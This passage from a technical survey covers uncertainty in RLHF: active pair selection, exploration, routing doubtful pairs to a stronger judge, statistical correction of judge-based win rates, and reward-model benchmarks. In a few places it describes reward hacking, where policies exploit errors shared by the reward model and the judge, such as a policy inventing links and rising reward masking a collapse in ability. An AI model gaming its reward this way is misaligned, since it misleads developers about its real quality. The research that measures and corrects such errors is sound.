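Suppose P is 0.6. Without a nudge, training pushes the better answer up and the worse one down, each with a strength of 0.1. A nudge of 0.02 would change these strengths to 0.12 up and 0.08 down. One possible reason this helps is that pushing answers down can move probability to unscored text, as can happen in DPO.

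Comparing the online and information-directed methods comes closest to isolating the value of uncertainty, since both use the nudge and update equally often. The information-directed method also has a larger reward head, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head did not help the other methods. They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring very large gains, but they give no separate multiple for either, so uncertainty's share of the tenfold saving is unknown. The experiment is still good evidence that uncertainty helps in choosing what to label.

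An infomax rule did well here after falling behind in 2024, and the source of the candidates may explain the difference. In the earlier experiment, the 100 candidates always came from the same weak model, so many informative pairs contained poor answers. Here the candidates come from a policy that keeps improving, so labels are less likely to go to answers nobody would want.

### Choosing pairs for direct preference optimisation

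The most informative pair of answers for a reward model isn't necessarily the best pair for training a policy directly. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected answers from 30 language models, used different rules to pick two answers per prompt, and had a language-model judge label the pairs. On each rule's dataset, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model, in percentage points, on the average of four benchmarks and on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

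| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Policy after DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best answer by one posterior draw, worst by another | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible preference | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Highest and lowest judge score | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

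Infomax and double Thompson sampling produced worse policies than random selection. Double Thompson sampling tends to pick two good answers, and DPO learns little from a pair without a clear difference in quality. The two rules that use uncertainty to target large differences in quality did much better. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by these rules outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

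It is less clear that the uncertainty estimate is why they did better. Melikidze and colleagues did not test picking the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, which would look for large differences without using uncertainty. The Qwen rule, also used for Olmo 3, needs neither uncertainty nor labels and gave the best DPO result, though its pairs were poor training data for a reward model. More than half of the best-and-worst rule's advantage over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. The ranking also depends on the training method. With two alternatives to DPO, random pairs and double Thompson sampling worked much better, but only with large datasets.

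Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, report that active selection gave little or no benefit over random selection in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Win rates were about the same, and each round of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. This result doesn't test reward-model uncertainty, because their rule picks the prompts for which the policy's answers are most varied, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. *CoAct* (2026) describes a version of the earlier method behind this rule that instead picks the pairs whose order is least certain.

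Oh and colleagues did find one benefit of active selection. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on harmlessness data, with a safety reward model as the judge. Random selection lowered the model's accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, while active selection hardly changed it. A few of the random runs had collapsed, so active selection made training more reliable, but it didn't improve the win rate.

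### When optimism asks the wrong question

All of these methods first sample answers and then decide which to label. Another group uses optimism to change which answers the policy generates. Among the reward functions that fit the labels reasonably well, these methods favour one under which the best policy would have a very high reward, and then train the policy on it. This should lead the policy to generate answers that might be excellent.

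*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that optimism can fail for a very long time, because a preference label reveals only the difference between two answers. In its example there are three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the algorithm measures optimism relative to a fixed baseline policy that mostly writes the good answer. If the first comparison involves only the two bad answers, the most optimistic reward function gives the good answer the lowest possible reward, because this puts the bad answers as far above the baseline as possible. The policy then keeps writing the bad answers, and annotators keep comparing them with each other, which cannot reveal that the good answer is better.

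With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the bound gives at least a 16% chance that the policy stays far from optimal for about 11,000 rounds. Comparing each new answer with one from the reference policy would fix this example, but it can fail when the reference policy nearly always writes a terrible answer. The new answer then wins almost every time, so the labels don't show which of two good answers is better.

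Li and Yan propose comparing answers from the current policy with answers from the previous one. They prove that total regret over T rounds then grows roughly as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is √T when β is 0 and T^(2/3) when β is 1. Earlier bounds grow only as √T, but include a factor exponential in the range of rewards divided by β. The new proof covers a fixed list of answers with no prompts, so it gives little indication of how the method would perform with a language model.

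Infomax avoids the failure in the first example if the good answer is among the candidates, because it directly selects the comparison with the most uncertain result. But it can't select an answer that the policy never generates.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds an optimistic bonus to online DPO. The bonus is larger for pairs whose embedding difference is poorly covered by past comparisons. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1 for ordinary DPO and 40.1 for the best earlier exploration method. Doubling the exploration weight lowered the win rate on prompts like the training ones from 74.1% to 72.4%, about the same as for ordinary DPO.

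The formula makes it hard to credit these gains to the uncertainty estimate. In practice, the objective includes this term for each past comparison:

σ(β log(π/π_ref) + bonus)

The bonus doesn't depend on the policy, so it can affect training only by changing the slope of the logistic function σ. At the paper's default setting, a typical bonus is about 0.02, which changes the slope by at most 2%. The choice of comparisons had a clearer effect. The average reward after three rounds was −2.63 when each pair had one answer from the reference policy and one from the previous policy, compared with 0.21 when both came from the current policy. This fits Li and Yan's warning about comparisons with a weak reference policy.

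### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can also use a reward model's uncertainty during reinforcement learning to decide when to ask a stronger judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model that takes two answers together and estimates the difference in their rewards. They use this estimate when its uncertainty is low and send the other pairs to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before giving a verdict.

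The uncertainty comes from a spectral-normalised Gaussian process. Spectral normalisation limits how much the network's layers can distort distances, so a pair unlike the training data should also have an unusual embedding. The final layer turns the embedding into a long list of random cosine features φ, which approximate a Gaussian process, and computes a raw difference g from them. The uncertainty u and the reported difference are:

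u = √(1 + λ · φ′Σφ)

estimated difference = g/u

Here λ is a scaling factor, and the matrix Σ is small in directions that the training pairs covered well, as H⁻¹ is for the Bayesian linear head. A pair similar to the training pairs has u close to 1. If g is 2, the model predicts a preference of 88% when u is 1 and 80% when u is 1.45. Xu and colleagues use u alone to decide where to send a pair, regardless of how close the two answers are. A stronger judge can make up for what the reward model hasn't learned, but it can't resolve disagreement between people.

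Reinforcement learning can use these differences directly. With K answers to a prompt, the advantage of answer i is its average lead over the others:

A_i = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ (r_i − r_j), summed over the other answers j

Each difference in scores can come from either the reward model or the judge. A win, tie or loss from the judge is treated as a preference probability of 1 − ε, ½ or ε, for a small ε, and converted to the corresponding difference in scores. With ε = 0.01, a win counts as a lead of 4.6. Suppose the reward model estimates that one answer leads each of three others by 0.5. Its advantage, the average lead, is then 0.5. If one of those pairs goes to the judge and the answer wins, its advantage rises to 1.9. Sending the pairs the reward model is least sure about to the judge can therefore give those pairs the most influence, which is the opposite of what a pessimistic penalty does.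 This is reasonable only if the judge is usually right.

To test the uncertainty estimate, Xu and colleagues compared using it to choose pairs for the judge with choosing the same number of pairs at random. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
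| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |

Without the judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, where many wrong answers have an attractive style. With the judge on every pair, accuracy rose to 92.3% and 88.1%, respectively. Sending only the most uncertain 9% of RewardBench pairs to the judge thus gave 38% of the possible gain, so u helps find the reward model's mistakes.

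The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing methods at equal numbers of calls slightly favors selection by uncertainty. That method still did better on RewardBench at equal running time. In about 540 seconds, it scored 90.6% with 24% of pairs judged, while random selection scored 89.1% with 42.5% judged. Judging every pair took 1,113 seconds, and using only the reward model took 107.

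The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues trained a policy, using about 20,000 prompts with four answers each. The policy trained with the reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard. When the judge handled about 18% of pairs, the win rate was 29.8% if the pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 28.5% if they were chosen at random. Choosing by uncertainty also gave better results than random selection on AlpacaEval 2 (26.5% versus 26.0%) and MT-Bench (7.71 versus 7.45). But with fewer judge calls, the policies trained with random selection won 26.5% and 27.7% on Arena-Hard, less than the policy trained without a judge. Either results vary between runs by as much as the differences being measured, or a few extreme verdicts from the judge can make training worse.

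### What the judge can't correct

The gap between two scores is a poor substitute for an uncertainty estimate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared ways to choose which of 500 prompts to send to a more reliable judge when only a quarter could be sent. Sending the prompts with the smallest score gaps captured only 5% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought. Asking the original judge for an interval around each score and sending the prompts with the widest intervals captured 26%. Judging each answer five times and using the spread of the scores as the uncertainty estimate did about as well.

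Routing also requires repeated calls to the judge, because Xu and colleagues don't use its verdicts to retrain the reward model. The reward model therefore remains uncertain about the same kinds of pair, whereas in active learning each label also improves later scores. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the verdicts to the training data, or sending the most uncertain pairs to people. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reduces computation differently, by using a reward model that reasons at length only when its own uncertainty is high.

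A more serious problem is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the reward model. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 21% of the hardest RM-Bench pairs. If both models favour long answers, sending a pair to the judge confirms the error and can strengthen it, since the verdict is worth 4.6 points. All three tests of the trained policy also used language-model judges, so they might reward the same preference.

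Pairs on which the reward model is confidently wrong also never reach the judge. A developer could send the judge a small random sample of the confident pairs. This would gain somewhat less accuracy per call, but it would show how often the reward model is wrong when its uncertainty estimate is low. People would need to label part of that sample to reveal the errors that both models share.

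## Uncertainty in evaluation scores

Developers grade a finished model with much the same tools they use to train it. If a judge model prefers the new model's answer to an older model's in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, the reported win rate is 60%. People may prefer the new answers at a quite different rate, and the usual error bar accounts for only part of that difference.

If a model scores 60% on 1,000 prompts, another 1,000 prompts would give a slightly different score. The standard error from the choice of prompts is √(0.6 · 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 57% to 63%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate and report these error bars.

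Judges also make random mistakes. The interval already reflects the scatter these add to the 1,000 verdicts, but not the shift they cause in the average. A judge that reverses one verdict in five at random turns a true win rate of 70% into a measured rate of 62% on average, however many prompts the developer uses. The interval also leaves out systematic errors, such as a consistent preference for long answers.

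### Measuring with a second reward model

The judge's most misleading errors are those it shares with the reward model used in training, because the policy has learned to produce answers that benefit from them. In an early test of this, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained policies against the first reward model and scored them with the second.

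The two 52-billion-parameter reward models gave the policy similar average scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. A developer who measured progress only with the model used in training would have counted this difference as improvement. Smaller reward models were less robust.

The second reward model can detect only errors specific to one half of the data. Bai and colleagues warn that both models may fail in the same way, and their account of the labelling suggests how. They did not expect annotators to check facts, and the annotators often preferred answers with broken web links. Both halves of the data would include this preference, so a policy that invented links could score higher on both models. During a later round of training, annotators' comparisons of the policies did not match the reward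 models' predictions.

### Correcting for a judge's known errors

If people label some of the comparisons too, a developer can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the win rate. Sensitivity is the share of true wins that the judge marks as wins, and specificity is the share of true losses that it marks as losses. The formula is the same as the one for checkers with known error rates, applied to a win rate instead of a reward. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

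true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, an observed rate of 60% is corrected to 0.4/0.6, or 66.7%, which lies outside the interval of 57% to 63%. The correction doesn't always raise the score. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

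Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula to judge models and work out its error. With p for the observed rate, θ for the true rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of comparisons that only the judge evaluates, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of true wins and losses that people have labelled. In the example, if the developer knew the judge's accuracy exactly, the margin would be 5.1 points on either side of 66.7%, up from 3.0 for the raw rate, because the formula divides by 0.6. Estimating that accuracy from 200 labelled comparisons, about 133 wins and 67 losses, increases the margin to 10.5 points. Even an unlimited number of verdicts from the judge would only reduce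 it to 9.2 points.

The same 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.5 points. Lee and colleagues show that their correction can improve on human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85. They tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

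### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula does badly here because it uses the human labels only to learn about the judge, although they also measure the win rate directly. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = human rate on the labelled set + λ · (judge's rate on the other comparisons − judge's rate on the labelled set)

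Suppose people mark 65% of the 200 labelled comparisons as wins, while the judge marks 59% of those and 60% of the other 1,000. The labelled set was apparently slightly harder than the rest, so the estimate rises a little above 65%. The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, about 0.46 here. The table shows the margins for a true rate of 66.7%, calculated with large-sample formulas.

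| Method | Data | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 1,000 judge verdicts | 3.0, but centred on 60% |
| Human labels alone | 200 labels | 6.5 |
| Correction formula | Both | 10.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | Both | 6.8 |
| PPI++, best λ | Both | 5.6 |

When the judge is poor, the best λ is close to zero and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the correction formula's denominator becomes small and its margin of error very large.

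PPI++ can be biased when the labelled comparisons don't resemble the unlabelled ones. Lee and colleagues simulate a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a model whose true rate is 50%. If the labelled set comes from a weaker model with a true rate of 25%, prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 gives an estimate of 40%. The correction formula still gives 50% if the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

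Later papers address harder cases. For example, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) covers small samples, and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers ranking tasks.

### When the judge's errors depend on the model

It is doubtful that a judge's error rates stay constant after a model is trained against a reward model. Suppose a developer measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the starting model's answers, and both are 0.8. Training then shifts the model toward a style that the judge scores higher, so specificity falls to 0.6 on the new answers while sensitivity stays at 0.8. If the model's true win rate is 50%, the judge's verdicts give 60%, and correcting with the original error rates raises this to 66.7%. To avoid this mistake, the developer needs human labels for the trained model's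 answers.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which the correction made a wrong ranking look more certain. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher. When Mistral Large judged the answers, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
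|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Only PPI++ put the right model clearly ahead, and even its interval did not contain the true lead. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each model, with an interval, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. In mathematics, where the judge was better and the models were practically tied, the raw verdicts still showed Qwen ahead, with an interval that excluded zero.

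Correction can also improve a ranking. Lee and colleagues ranked six older chatbots by win rate on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's errors, and repeated this with 100 random splits. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never matched the order from the human votes, while the corrected ones matched it in 37% of the splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw order was right in 86% of the splits, and correction reduced this to 46% because the estimated error rates were too noisy. When 40% of the votes were used for the correction, the corrected order was right in 75% of the splits, while the raw order's rate fell to 61% because fewer comparisons remained for the test.

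### Choosing the best checkpoint

Developers often save many checkpoints during training, score each one and release the best. The optimizer's curse applies here too. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60%, and the developer measures each on 2,000 prompts, with a standard error of 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will average about 62%. Many of the gains reported for uncertainty methods are no larger than this 2-point difference.

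A simple remedy is to widen the interval as if the developer were making a claim about all 20 checkpoints at once. This Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by 20, which raises the margin from 2.1 to 3.3 points. It is valid even if the errors are correlated, as they will be when every checkpoint answers the same prompts. But a checkpoint that never had a chance of winning widens the interval as much as a close rival does.

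*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) removes most of that unnecessary width. The simplest version of its method starts with the Bonferroni margin and looks at the checkpoint furthest behind the winner. If that checkpoint trails by more than four times the margin, the method drops it, subtracts a tiny amount from the permitted chance of error, and recalculates the margin for the rest. It repeats this until the worst remaining checkpoint trails by no more than four times the current margin. If 15 of the 20 checkpoints trail by 20 points, the margin below the winner's score shrinks from 3.3 to 2.8 points. If no other checkpoint is close to the winner, the margin approaches the ordinary 2.1 points.

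The method can also list which candidates might be the best. On Chatbot Arena data from 2024, Zrnic and Fithian narrowed the possible winners by win rate to six models at 90% confidence, compared with nine under the Bonferroni correction. One of the six was an early version of GPT-3.5, perhaps because it had faced weaker opponents. Only one model remained when they used the Bradley-Terry score, which accounts for the strength of opponents.

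*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the estimate by adding randomness to the selection. A developer with enough prompts could avoid both methods by scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts. These remedies deal only with luck in the measurements. If the judge overrates a style that one checkpoint has learned, that checkpoint will win again on new prompts.

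### What reward-model benchmarks predict

A benchmark for reward models could predict, with little compute, which ones will train good policies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, the reward model must score the one acceptable answer above three others, so guessing gets 25%.

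The sixth area, with 102 prompts, comes closer to testing calibration. Its questions have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and for a gap between the two groups that exceeds the spread among the correct answers. But RewardBench 2 still measures accuracy and relative margins, not calibration, because multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would change none of its results, even though it would raise a predicted preference of 73% to 99.995%.

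Other researchers have measured calibration on existing benchmarks. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) calculates the expected calibration error of models on RewardBench 2 and finds that well-calibrated models tend to be accurate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors of 5% to 27% on the original RewardBench. *WildReward* (2026) reports less than 3% on part of RM-Bench, after fitting two parameters to half of the data. These figures describe average confidence, whereas *RewardUQ* also scores the intervals around individual rewards.

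A reward model's accuracy predicts how well it selects answers better than it predicts the quality of a policy trained with it. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven standard benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. They then trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a comparable model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) averaged 60.3. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies about as good as the DPO model.

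Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They had started from a different base model than the policy or been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model. They also report each policy's best intermediate checkpoint, which hides any later decline. Two reward models can therefore look equally good even if one leads to much worse overoptimisation.

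Best-of-16 stays close to the original model's answers, while PPO can move far from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy on a benchmark's fixed answers may be misleading when the policy's answers are very different. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of reinforcement learning.

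How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy results also depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on CARE, a test of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

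*R-Align* (2026) trained two policies, each with a different judge model. The two judges had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other's average score on them collapsed.
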